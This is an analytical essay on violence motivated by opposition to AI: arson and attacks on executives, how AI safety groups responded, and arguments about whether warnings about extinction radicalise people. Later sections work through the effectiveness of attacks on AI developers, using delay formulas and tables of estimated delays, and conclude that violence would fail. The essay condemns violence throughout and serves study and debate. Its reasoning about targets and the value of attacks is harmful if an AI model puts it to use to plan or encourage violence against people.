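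European anarchists, some of whom mention AI, have committed larger acts of sabotage. In January 2026 an arson attack on Berlin's electricity supply left about 45,000 households in the south-west of the city without power, some for days. A letter claiming responsibility was signed by Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), a name that left-wing militants have used for sabotage in and around Berlin since 2011. The letter criticised the energy use of AI and data centres but named the fossil-fuel industry as the main target. The attack was organised non-state violence with AI as one grievance among several, and it harmed people who had nothing to do with building AI.

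The "Zizians" are a small American group around a blogger known as Ziz. Police and prosecutors have linked people in the group to several killings between 2022 and 2025. The dead include a California landlord who had been in a long dispute with members, the parents of one member, and a Border Patrol agent shot during a traffic stop in Vermont. None of them developed AI. Writers cite the case in this debate because several members came from the circles around San Francisco where Yudkowsky's ideas about AI spread, and because Ziz also wrote about the dangers of AI. The killings may show how a small, isolated group can become violent, but counting them as attacks on AI developers would make the record look far deadlier than it is.

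### Is it terrorism?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). According to Exame's summary, the study defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and who want to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. It concludes that both April attacks qualify.

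That is a reasonable reading of both cases, but it goes beyond what any court has found. In Indianapolis, the intent to kill is inferred from 13 bullets fired at the door of an occupied house. In San Francisco, the lawyers dispute intent. If a court accepted that Moreno-Gama had no desire to harm anyone, his attack would no longer meet the definition.

The study found no deaths, no link between the two attackers, no organisation behind them and no sign of a looser campaign in which separate attackers inspire one another. McCabe would revise that judgement if later attackers copied the methods or targets of earlier ones, if extremist groups openly backed such attacks, or if more opponents of AI came to believe that protest and elections could not stop it. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas are already trying to exploit the issue, putting up banners and stickers that combine opposition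 to data centres with antisemitism. The study nevertheless advises the authorities not to treat peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation.

Opponents of AI want different things, which is one obstacle to a campaign. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement and that anti-technology extremism has no single ideology.

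### Theories of anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* is the first full-length academic study of anti-technology extremism. He distinguishes three kinds of grievance. Material grievances concern lost jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern identity, such as the feeling that machines are taking the meaning out of human life. Existential grievances come from seeing technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilisation. Lubrano finds violent opposition mainly among anarchists who favour insurrection, eco-extremists who attack in the name of wild nature, and eco-fascists who combine environmentalism with racism.

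Vulkangruppe fits the anarchist milieu fairly well. Moreno-Gama's alleged grievance is clearly existential, but no published evidence ties him to any of the three milieus. His fear of extinction came from a different set of ideas, whose best-known advocates want governments to act.

A theoretical article published in a counterterrorism journal in April 2026 extends Lubrano's work to AI and argues that violence may increasingly come from outside established movements. It sorts grievances into three domains. Economic grievances include lost work, concentrated wealth and the pollution that some communities bear for AI. Grievances about state and institutional power range from surveillance and military uses to the fear that governments cannot control a danger to civilisation. Social and personal grievances include the erosion of communities and direct harm to individuals.

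The article's main idea is an "accountability gap". When an automated system rejects a benefits claim, the claimant may find that no particular person made the decision. The engineers wrote the rules months earlier and had never heard of her, and the official only read out the result. The article proposes that people with no proper target for their anger turn it on whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous executive or a data centre.

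This plausibly explains how a worker who loses a job to software might come to hate a chief executive he has never met, but it fits the two April attacks less well. Gibson had publicly backed a particular project. Altman is famous, but he also runs the company whose work the attacker allegedly feared. In both cases the attacker could point to a decision and a person responsible for it, so there wasn't much of a gap. The idea may be more useful for other cases, such as an attack by someone who has lost benefits or a job.

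The article describes itself as a theoretical framework built from historical analogies and early cases. It does not test hypotheses against representative data or try to predict how often violence will occur. It argues that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably make violence more likely.

### What two attacks can show

Two attacks are too few to reliably estimate how often more will occur. If such attacks occur independently and at a steady average rate, two in a year are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about one every four years to seven a year. The rate may also not be steady, because AI and public anger about it are both changing quickly.

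The attacks came four days apart, which made them look like the start of a wave. Two unrelated attacks falling at random within a year would land that close together only about 2% of the time, but this figure overstates the evidence for a link, because people asked about the interval only after seeing it, and many other coincidences would have seemed just as meaningful. Some evidence also suggests that the first attack didn't set off the second. According to Maxwell's report, Moreno-Gama was in a San Francisco hotel from 6 April, the day of the Indianapolis shooting, so he had probably decided to travel before he could have heard of it. News of the shooting might still have encouraged him once he was there.

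The evidence of motive on record is a three-word note and a long document that no court has examined. They suggest that a local dispute and a fear of extinction can each lead to an attack, but they can't show which is more dangerous or whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely. Answering the second question would require knowing how many people heard the warnings and did nothing violent, and how many of the attackers would have found another cause.

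Mental illness is even harder to assess, because only one of the two attackers has been identified, even provisionally. The public hasn't seen his diagnosis, and his lawyer has a duty to present it in the way that helps him most. This is too little evidence to conclude either that violence over AI is mainly a psychiatric problem or that illness played no real part. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so a diagnosis can't fully explain why this man allegedly did. It also can't explain why he chose Altman. His beliefs about AI might explain that choice, but many peaceful people share them.

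## How AI safety advocates and their critics responded

AI safety groups began condemning the attack on Altman's home the day it happened, and critics began blaming them for it the same day. Some critics also claimed that the condemnations were insincere and that the movement had always favoured violence. The groups' earlier writing doesn't support that claim, although a founder of one group had written about AI developers being shot.

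### Before the attacks

By the end of 2024, PauseAI and Stop AI had both forbidden talk of violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's account of this is the most useful because she is a critic of both groups. In a review of 2024, she wrote that neither permitted "even joking about violence". She repeated the passage in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, written after the November 2025 lockdown at OpenAI. She also thought the groups needed to condemn violence more strongly.

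PauseAI US said in November 2025 that it vets protesters' signs and rejects any with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. It also said that a volunteer keeps the crowd from blocking the pavement. The international group PauseAI counts property damage as violence, according to an Atlantic article quoted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the magazine that its protests consist of people standing in one place and "maybe speaking a message".

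Stop AI's record is more mixed. The group may never have practised violence, but its leaders did not always speak as its rules required. In September 2024 its co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions proportionate to the danger, many AI developers would be shot. He may have been remarking on the developers' recklessness, but the statement is hard to reconcile with a ban on jokes. The group was also hostile to other advocates. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* called its approach to the rest of the AI safety world extremely adversarial, and its X account once called the head of LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI, a "pro-extinction murderer". In April 2026 Stop AI said that it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism". Duffy reported that the same post said the group had removed both founders after "provocative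 statements regarding violence".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, rejected violence in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On an undated page titled *Are you saying we should panic?*, they respond to people who ask how they can be sincere if they haven't started attacking AI researchers. They say violence would make things worse, partly by making countries less able to cooperate. They tell any reader whose calculations favour violence to stop calculating and follow moral rules. The page refers to two older texts in which Yudkowsky had already discussed the subject.

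The LessWrong post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* was online by March 2026, before either April attack. It gives 18 reasons to expect violence to backfire, from officials refusing to meet advocates to opponents staging an attack and blaming advocates for it. One commenter objected that supporters of violence would not come forward to correct the post's mistakes. The writer agreed, and said they had asked two AIs for criticism but had left out the best case for violence in case someone quoted it out of context. The post is therefore better evidence of its writer's position than of whether the argument is right.

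These texts mostly argue that violence would fail, and some critics took this as an admission that advocates would support it if it worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes that AI will probably kill everyone if development continues as it is, rejected that inference in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He condemned violence as immoral even if it were effective, and wrote that people dwell on effectiveness because almost everyone already agrees about the morality. The practical argument may also reach someone who has convinced himself that violence is morally justified.

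### After the threat to OpenAI

The man whose alleged threats led to the lockdown in November 2025 was Stop AI's other co-founder. According to the group, he assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to its money. Stop AI's leaders met him later that day, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. They did not think he was an immediate danger. On the morning of 21 November they found his home unlocked and empty.

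Stop AI alerted the police and the AI companies, kept him away from its money, and expelled him. At least one advocate outside the group, who wrote *You can't trust violence*, also phoned companies to warn them. John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, publicly begged the missing man not to hurt anyone. Sherman also took down an interview with the man and a documentary made with Stop AI. He may have wanted to stop spreading the man's views, but he also made it harder for outsiders to judge what the movement had been broadcasting, although Weiss-Blatt had kept copies.

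Stop AI's public statement ended with a message telling the man that the group cared about him and that "We WILL win". One reader commenting on *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* called that really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might come for them. The complaint is fair, but the group's warnings matter more than its tone. Stop AI reported its own founder and drew worldwide attention to very damaging information about itself, which a group that secretly wanted violence would have had little reason to do.

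### After the firebomb

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on the dangers of powerful technologies and is PauseAI's largest single funder, responded on 10 April. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the police to hold those responsible to account.

PauseAI had more to explain, because Moreno-Gama had used its server on Discord, a chat platform. The group said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. Its moderators had flagged one of his 34 messages as ambiguous and warned him, but they banned him only after the attack. One moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.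 Disclosing this made PauseAI's account easier to believe, although the details come from the group itself.

Goldman quoted a message of his from December 2025: "it's time to actually act". It looks like a warning in hindsight, but before the attack moderators would have seen it on a server full of people urging one another to act, mostly by writing to politicians or joining a march.

He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators firmly told him it would, and he stopped posting. Stop AI says this happened several months before the attack. The moderators enforced their rule, but they also lost track of him. They could hardly have reported him to the police for asking about a forum's rules, and nobody has said that they knew of his messages to PauseAI. In the November case, the group knew the man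 personally and had heard him renounce nonviolence, so it had something to report.

PauseAI and Stop AI said they would carry on as before. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gave people "something other than violence to do". Fournes told Duffy that PauseAI would "double down" on lawful advocacy.

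Zvi, who was on their side, thought this was not enough. He praised most advocates but told a few to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying the companies had brought the violence on themselves. He called a statement by Reichstadter about the attack "quite bad". He accepted that PauseAI sincerely opposed violence, but thought it should take the possible effects of its rhetoric more seriously.

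### Altman's post

On the afternoon of the attack, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he wrote that he hoped might dissuade the next person from throwing a firebomb at their house. He then wrote that "words have power too", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long and critical profile of him. Someone had warned him that it made things more dangerous for him, but he had brushed this aside. He wrote that he was now awake in the middle of the night and angry, and thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives".

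He did not dismiss the fears that prosecutors attribute to his attacker, and called fear of AI justified. He wrote that society urgently needed new policies to withstand threats from AI, and that a few companies should not make the most important decisions about the future. He said much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern about very high stakes. He welcomed good-faith debate, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" so that there would be fewer explosions in fewer homes, "figuratively and literally". In a separate statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that violence had no place in a democracy, whichever side of the debate the victim was on.

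The weak part of Altman's post is the suggestion that a magazine profile had put him in danger. NonZero Newsletter read the passage as suggesting a causal link between the profile and the firebomb. Zvi, who thought the profile fair, doubted that its timing had anything to do with the firebomb. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's server about two years earlier, and had reportedly talked of attacking technology executives months before the profile appeared. Altman later said he regretted his choice of words in the passage.

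Other journalists objected to the request for calm because of who was making it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* expressed reluctance to criticise a man who had just been through such an attack, but pointed out that he and other heads of AI companies had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* went further and called the executives' warnings partly a sales tactic. If warnings about extinction do push people towards violence, the executives who gave them share the responsibility, but this doesn't establish whether the warnings have that effect.

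### The charge that warnings radicalise people

Weiss-Blatt's charge starts from the idea that a belief in imminent extinction could weaken someone's ordinary reasons for holding back, and it does not depend on any advocate having called for violence. A person who expects to be dead in a few years has little to fear from prison. Stop AI's missing co-founder said in an October 2024 interview that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. Someone who believes this might also come to see AI developers as people about to kill his family, and feel that attacking them is a way to defend it. If he spends his time in a group that talks constantly about how little time is left, he will hear few reasons to calm down.

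Nearly everyone who hears the warnings will stay peaceful, and the charge is consistent with that. But millions of people have now heard the warnings, including some who are young, isolated or mentally ill, and one person is enough to kill someone. On this view, an advocate can sincerely condemn violence and still make it more likely, much as a company can sell a product that is safe for most customers and dangerous for a few.

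Weiss-Blatt also deserves some credit for saying this early. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber, the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Within a year, Stop AI had expelled its co-founder for the assault and said he had renounced nonviolence. Less than five months later, police arrested a man who had visited the forums of both Stop AI and PauseAI.

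Others made narrower or broader versions of the charge. Dean Ball wrote, in a post quoted by The Straits Times, that the movement's rhetoric "always had the potential to cause violence" and that this was no longer hypothetical. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that "some of the conversation" about AI was not responsible and that putting such ideas out had consequences (reported in Fortune, 2026). Shoshana Weissmann, whose post Zvi quotes, wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and that "it has to stop". Ball and Lehane objected to how people talk about AI, which advocates could change while still giving their warning, but Weissmann's demand would require them to stop giving it.

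### The replies

Yudkowsky's first reply, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, is that a belief doesn't become false because someone might use it to justify violence. If superintelligence would kill everyone, that would remain true however people reacted to hearing it. His opponents rarely state the opposite view explicitly, but anyone who treats the violence as a reason to dismiss the danger is relying on it.

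His second reply concerns speech. He accepts that a movement's leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and says that they do ask. They can't succeed every time, because any large population includes some mentally ill people. If a society dropped every subject that an unstable person might react to, unstable people would decide what everyone else could discuss. Yudkowsky adds that silence does more harm when the danger is greater. He thinks current AI could already do as much harm as a hostile state, which would make criticism of the companies building it especially important.

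This is a strong answer to Weissmann, but it only partly answers Ball. Someone can avoid calling the engineers murderers and still warn that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Zvi makes roughly this distinction. He defends blunt predictions, including the title of Yudkowsky's book, but objects to moral labels for the people involved, even when the speaker thinks the labels are accurate. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a listener who accepts the prediction and believes the engineers know the risk can conclude on his own that they are murderers.

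Some critics called warnings about AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning public speech that makes violence likely, although nobody can predict who will commit it or when. Tenobrus, an X user whom Yudkowsky and Zvi both quote, called the idea unfalsifiable and said that the American left and right had each used it to blame opponents for violence they had not committed. Tenobrus distinguished it from incitement, in which a speaker urges an attack. Tenobrus's objection is right about single cases, because after almost any attack someone can find a public figure who said something similar to what the attacker believed. But researchers could study whether a kind of speech raises the number of attacks.

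Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human values, publicly disagreed with Lehane. He called the violence unjustified and thought a few bad actors might have encouraged it, but he objected to lumping all critics of AI together as "doomers" and suggesting they should keep their concerns to themselves. He wrote that the company should earn trust by being honest about risks. After reading Lehane's full remarks, he softened his criticism because Lehane had also said that people had "objective, legitimate reasons to have questions" about AI.

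*You can't trust violence* calls it a double standard to blame the AI safety movement, since people usually treat political murders as the acts of deranged individuals and don't condemn whole movements for them. It also says that AI's unacceptable risks are "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A commenter replied that followers of dangerous ideologies also consider their core beliefs facts. The commenter did not think the movement was dangerous, but warned its members against assuming that they were safe because they were right.

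### Taunts

Yudkowsky wrote that some accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster, had been goading safety advocates to turn violent before and after the attack on Altman's home. He conceded that these were "bad apples and not a bad barrel", and pointed out that another accelerationist had protested in the replies to one of the taunts.

Zvi reproduced about a dozen of the posts. One asked Elmore why she did not bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Another said that people who expected extinction but stayed peaceful were cowards. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *You can't trust violence* describe the same taunt, so advocates had evidently been hearing it for some time.

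The posts are real, but their writers' motives are unclear. Yudkowsky argues that people taunt an opponent into fighting only when they expect to gain from the fight, so the taunts show that violence would hurt his side. Some of the writers may have expected to gain, but others seem to have been accusing the advocates of hypocrisy, sure that they would do nothing and wanting to embarrass them. An unstable reader could take either kind of post as a dare. Anyone who holds advocates responsible for how the most fragile person in their audience might react should hold the taunters to the same standard.

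Critics of AI also faced some hostility. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him. Zvi also describes accelerationists who argue that anyone who delays AI is a murderer because AI will cure diseases. Their reasoning closely resembles that of the advocates he had told to stop using the word "murderer".

### What would settle the charge

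Writers who blame the warnings often point to what Moreno-Gama had read. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* reports that he once thought ChatGPT was "awesome" for cheating on homework, and became a self-described "crusader" after reading critics such as Yudkowsky. It also reports that he quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. Months earlier he had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione. This evidence could be used to blame a critic of the industry, one of its leaders or the publicity around an unrelated killing.

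Even a shorter reading list would be weak evidence that believing AI is dangerous leads to violence. Ipsos found that a third of adults think the risk of extinction from AI is high. If this belief had no effect on violence, about one attacker in three would hold it. If it made people ten times as likely to attack, five attackers in six would hold it. An attacker would therefore be only 2.5 times as likely to hold the belief in the second case as in the first. Even that figure overstates the evidence from Moreno-Gama's case, because he came to public attention for allegedly attacking an AI executive, and almost anyone who does that will have strong views about AI.

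Warnings about AI could also affect whom a violent person attacks without affecting whether he attacks anyone. A man who was already going to hurt somebody might choose Altman because he had read that AI could cause human extinction, and might otherwise have chosen a politician. Advocates would still have reason to care, but the warnings would not have increased the total amount of violence.

Researchers could learn more by comparing attackers with peaceful people who used the same forums, held the same beliefs and were of similar age and mental health. The charge that warnings about AI contributed to the attacks would be stronger if the attackers had seen many more warnings, or had become interested in violence only after seeing them, and weaker if they had been looking for a violent cause before they found AI. Zvi noted that nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama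 and how far his existing beliefs drew him to its server. Dated messages, such as those that PauseAI's moderator stopped deleting, could help establish the order of events. There are so few attackers, though, that such a study would have to wait for more cases or draw on similar movements.

Researchers could test Zvi's advice about wording more quickly with an experiment. They could show randomly chosen people different versions of a warning about AI, some with words like "murderer" and some without, and then ask whether they approved of a specific attack. However, this would measure approval of violence, not violence itself.

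Comparing attacks by motive would also help. If attacks over jobs, surveillance and data centres increase as fast as attacks over extinction, warnings about extinction can't be the main reason for the rise. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, described the attack on Altman's home as another step in a quiet, years-long rise in anti-technology violence. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) blamed economic pain and inequality. Zvi expects that, over several years, most concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with extinction.

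PauseAI's defence needs evidence too. The group claims that without organised, peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Mauro Lubrano similarly advised Goldman that people who feel that nobody listens to them may grow more extreme, as Lubrano thinks the Luddites did. Testing this would require finding people who came to such a group with violent ideas and gave them up, but such cases leave little evidence. If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, the two peaceful groups he found did not dissuade him from violence.

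## Why attacking individuals would not stop AI

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that violence by individuals against AI developers would fail even if AI does threaten everyone's life. He addresses this argument to people who believe such violence is morally justified but may still care whether it would work.

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so stopping AI in one place protects nobody.
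2. When one person or company stops working on AI, others take over the work.
3. Cutting research by a small amount delays the disaster slightly and does not make it any smaller.
4. Violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and of politicians.
5. Violence by individuals therefore can't prevent extinction, and it damages the effort to win a worldwide ban, which could.

Anyone who fears superintelligence probably accepts the claim about borders, because it is part of what they fear. Yudkowsky's claims about others taking over the work and about the loss of sympathy depend on how companies, researchers and voters behave, so evidence could prove them wrong. The claim about small cuts is mostly arithmetic, but it assumes that nothing useful happens during the delay.

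### A danger that crosses borders

Yudkowsky sorts products by whom they can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks only an international agreement can deal with it. Driving an AI company out of one city would not protect that city's residents, and a worldwide ban that exempted Iceland would not protect anyone.

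He once gave the same answer to people proposing a national ban on new data centres until sensible regulations existed, telling them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. People can amend a proposed law in this way when someone points out a gap, but an attacker has no way to extend what he did to other countries.

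Readers of the essay disagreed about whether developers elsewhere would carry on. One argued that only the United States is racing to build superintelligence, so slowing American companies would make a large difference. Another replied that China is investing heavily and may be only a year or two behind. If the reply is correct, even closing every American company would delay superintelligence by only a year or two, and no lone attacker could achieve anything close to that. If only the United States is racing, it could end the race with an ordinary national law, which would make lobbying Congress more attractive but would add no reason to attack individuals.

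The claim about borders does not cover local grievances. If the person who shot at Ron Gibson's door objected only to that one data centre, Yudkowsky's argument does not show that violence for such a limited aim must fail. Only evidence about what such attacks have achieved can settle whether it does.

### Who would take over the work

Yudkowsky thinks people and companies in AI are very replaceable, meaning that others would take over the work if one of them stopped. He expects that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the company down, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders tried to end all of its AI research, the researchers would leave for other companies. AI companies already want more chips than they can buy, so if one closed, its competitors would buy the chips it would have used.

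Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about scientists. He says no single researcher holds the secret of superintelligence, because thousands of people are each looking for part of the solution. If one of them died just before finding a part, somebody else would find a different part a few months later. AI researchers sometimes say that quitting would achieve little because others would replace them. Yudkowsky thinks this is true, whether or not it excuses them.

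These are predictions about events that have not happened, and the essay gives no measurements. The nearest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and named an interim chief executive the same day. Nearly all the company's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within a week Altman was back. His employees clearly did not think anyone else would do as well. But they planned to continue the same work at another company, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

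### An illustration: one company closes

The effect of an AI company's closure on total AI research depends on how much of its work others take over. Suppose a company with a share *s* of the world's AI research closes for any reason, such as bankruptcy or a court order. If others take over a fraction *r* of its work, the closure removes *s* and the others restore *r* × *s*, which leaves 1 − *s*(1 − *r*) of the original research.

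Research does not slow down in proportion to the number of people who leave it. Some of them were duplicating one another's work, and some steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Yudkowsky uses the old joke that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. A common way to allow for this is to assume that speed grows as the number of researchers to the power *k*. If *k* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If *k* is 0.5, doubling the number makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. The time needed to reach superintelligence is then multiplied by

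(1 − *s*(1 − *r*))^(−*k*).

Suppose a company does 5% of all research, *k* is 0.5, and superintelligence is ten years away. If the company stopped its research, superintelligence would be delayed by about three months if nobody took over any of the work, or about nine days if others took over nine-tenths of it. The table shows the delay for other values.

| Fraction of the work that others take over | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
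|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 days | 95 days | 192 days |
| Half | 23 days | 47 days | 94 days |
| Nine-tenths | 5 days | 9 days | 18 days |

All the inputs are guesses, including the ten years. Closing a larger company, with a fifth of all research, would add about 14 months if *k* were 0.5 and nobody took over its work, but only 37 days if others took over nine-tenths of it. The formula leaves out much, including the supply of chips, and treats all researchers as equally productive. If the closure drew new money and recruits to the company's competitors, *r* could be greater than 1, and research would speed up.

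The illustration overstates the likely effect of an attack because it assumes that a whole company disappears. An attack on one executive would not normally do that, and OpenAI continued operating after the attack on Altman's home.

### What a delay is worth

Yudkowsky argues that campaigners against superintelligence can't count on small successes bringing small benefits, as they do in many other campaigns. Stopping one coal-fired power station leaves less carbon dioxide in the air and makes the world slightly cooler a century later. But once anyone builds superintelligence, he argues, everyone dies, however many companies dropped out along the way. Shutting down 5% of AI research would therefore delay the deaths a little rather than save 5% of humanity.

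Some readers replied that even a short delay is worth having. One wrote that if Google's AI laboratory shut down while it was in the lead, the world might gain months to pass global laws or learn how to control a superintelligence. This reader was defending local political efforts, but an attacker could use the same reasoning. The objection is a good one, because Yudkowsky's claim that a small cut saves nobody holds only if nobody finds a solution in the extra time. Anyone who sees a real chance of finding one each year should put some value on every extra month.

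The objection leaves out how an attack might change the chance of a solution. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 3% chance that governments agree on a ban that works, which gives a 26% chance over ten years. A delay of nine days would raise the 26% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a delay of three months would raise it by about 0.6 points. But if an attack made politicians slightly less willing to listen, and the yearly chance fell to 2.9%, the ten-year chance would drop by about 0.8 points, which is more than the three-month delay would add.

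The 3% is invented, but changing it would barely affect the comparison, which depends on the yearly chance multiplied by the time available. A three-month delay adds 2.6% to ten years, so a relative fall of about 2.5% in the yearly chance cancels it. For a nine-day delay, a fall of only 0.25% is enough. The same reasoning applies to someone hoping for a scientific solution, because an attack that made safety research slightly less productive would also cancel the delay.

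If attacks instead made a ban even slightly more likely, that could matter more than any delay they caused. One reader suggested that they might, by drawing attention to the cause and frightening people into changing their behaviour. The political effect of violence therefore matters far more than the days of delay it might gain, and Yudkowsky's case rests mainly on his claim that violence loses sympathy.

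To support that claim, he says statistics favour nonviolent movements, but he cites no study in the essay, and readers asked him for one. One reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, but gave only a 40% chance that it backfires.

If Yudkowsky is right about how people react to violence, peaceful advocates will lose sympathy after an attack whatever they say about it. Another reader thought that a movement could mostly avoid this by having a large official wing that condemns violence. But Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense for people to penalise any faction that seems to gain from violence, even when its leaders disown the attackers, because otherwise leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. He also complains that people have taken this too far with AI safety advocates, who are being blamed for somebody who was probably acting on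 his own.

### Frightened people and irreplaceable people

An attacker might hope to frighten other people out of AI, even if he could not shut anything down himself. One reader, imagining the attacker's reasoning, suggested that people work in AI for money and prestige but don't want to die violently, so a visible attack makes the job less attractive. If fear drove one researcher in twenty out of the field for good and nobody replaced them, the same formula with *k* at 0.5 implies that ten years of work would again take about three months longer. Companies that pay enormous salaries would presumably replace most of them.

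Rich companies can respond to attacks by hiring guards, which is much easier than giving up a business. Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at United Security, told AFP in April that demand from technology companies had clearly risen, though he has a service to sell. The Straits Times republished the report. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that attacks would drive out the most cautious researchers and leave those most comfortable with risk. It also predicts that leaders who feared for their lives would work faster, hoping that better technology would make them safe before their enemies reached them.

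There is little evidence yet for any of these predictions. In his post after the attack, Altman did not say that he would quit or that he would speed up. That is one man's public response, and frightened people may act differently from how they talk. The history of attacks on scientists in other fields is a better test than guesses about how engineers would feel.

The objection that the best researchers are rare is harder to dismiss. One reader argued that they can't be so easy to replace, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spent huge sums trying to catch up with the leading AI companies and failed. Their difficulties suggest that money can't quickly build a leading team, but they don't show that an existing team would collapse without one member. Colleagues know much of what a leading researcher knows, and several companies are competing near the front. If the leading company dropped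 out and the next one kept its own pace, the delay would be no longer than the gap between them.

An exceptional scientist might still have an idea that nobody else would reach for years. Yudkowsky's estimate of a few months is an assumption, although the history of science gives it some support. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, arrived at natural selection independently. Even if AI has such a scientist, nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Fame doesn't help much, because the best-known people in AI are mostly executives, whom their companies can replace.

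Some readers raised similar objections about infrastructure, but attacking it would do the same political damage, and AI development would still continue elsewhere.

A large number of attackers acting together would be organised violence, which has different problems from a lone attack. A great many people would have to keep a secret from states that see AI as a military priority. One reader observed that defeating the American and Chinese armed forces would be much harder than winning the argument over legislation. People who want a treaty can work in public and start with smaller laws.

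### Secrecy, retaliation and lost cooperation

Violence could also make AI more dangerous while barely changing how fast it arrives. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that companies would cite security as a reason to keep research secret, cancel outside audits and remove protection from whistleblowers. Governments might move decisions about AI into classified meetings run by defence agencies. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn that a system was dangerous. For someone who expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions, this harm would outweigh the benefit of a nine-day delay.

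Retaliation would also fall on people who had attacked nobody. The state could put peaceful groups under surveillance and seize their assets. Payment companies, web hosts and owners of meeting halls might refuse to deal with them. A group that can't collect donations or hire a hall will struggle to campaign for a treaty, even if no court finds that it did anything wrong.

The most serious damage to the movement may be the loss of cooperation with researchers. Some people inside AI companies share the advocates' fears, and they are better placed than anyone outside to notice a problem and report it. After an attack, their colleagues may treat them as security risks. Companies might also keep anyone sympathetic to the advocates away from senior staff, which would end the informal conversations that sometimes change people's minds. Employees who have lost a friend are unlikely to listen patiently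 to the movement they blame for the death.

The post is less convincing about China. It predicts that the Chinese government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would immediately stop dealing with any movement connected to such violence, and that this could end the hope of an international agreement. But governments negotiate treaties with each other, and it is hard to see why China would refuse to discuss AI with the US government because an American had attacked an American company. An attack would more likely harm unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western experts, which can help prepare for a treaty.

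The post also predicts that violence would bring forward leaders who like secrecy and quick decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that leaders are replaceable, because if it makes little difference who runs an AI company, a change of leader should do little harm. One possible answer is that leaders have more influence over how carefully their own company works than over whether the industry advances, but someone who believes this can't also treat all executives as interchangeable.

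Nearly all of these harms are predictions, and the post gives no cases in which they followed an attack. News reports have so far described much milder reactions than secret research and cancelled audits, mainly extra guards and the lockdown of OpenAI's office in November 2025. These reactions do put more distance between companies and their critics.

### "If you believed it, you would be violent"

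Some people argue that the advocates can't really believe AI is about to kill everyone, because they don't attack anyone. If they did believe it, the argument goes, they would do anything to stop it, including attacking the people who build AI.

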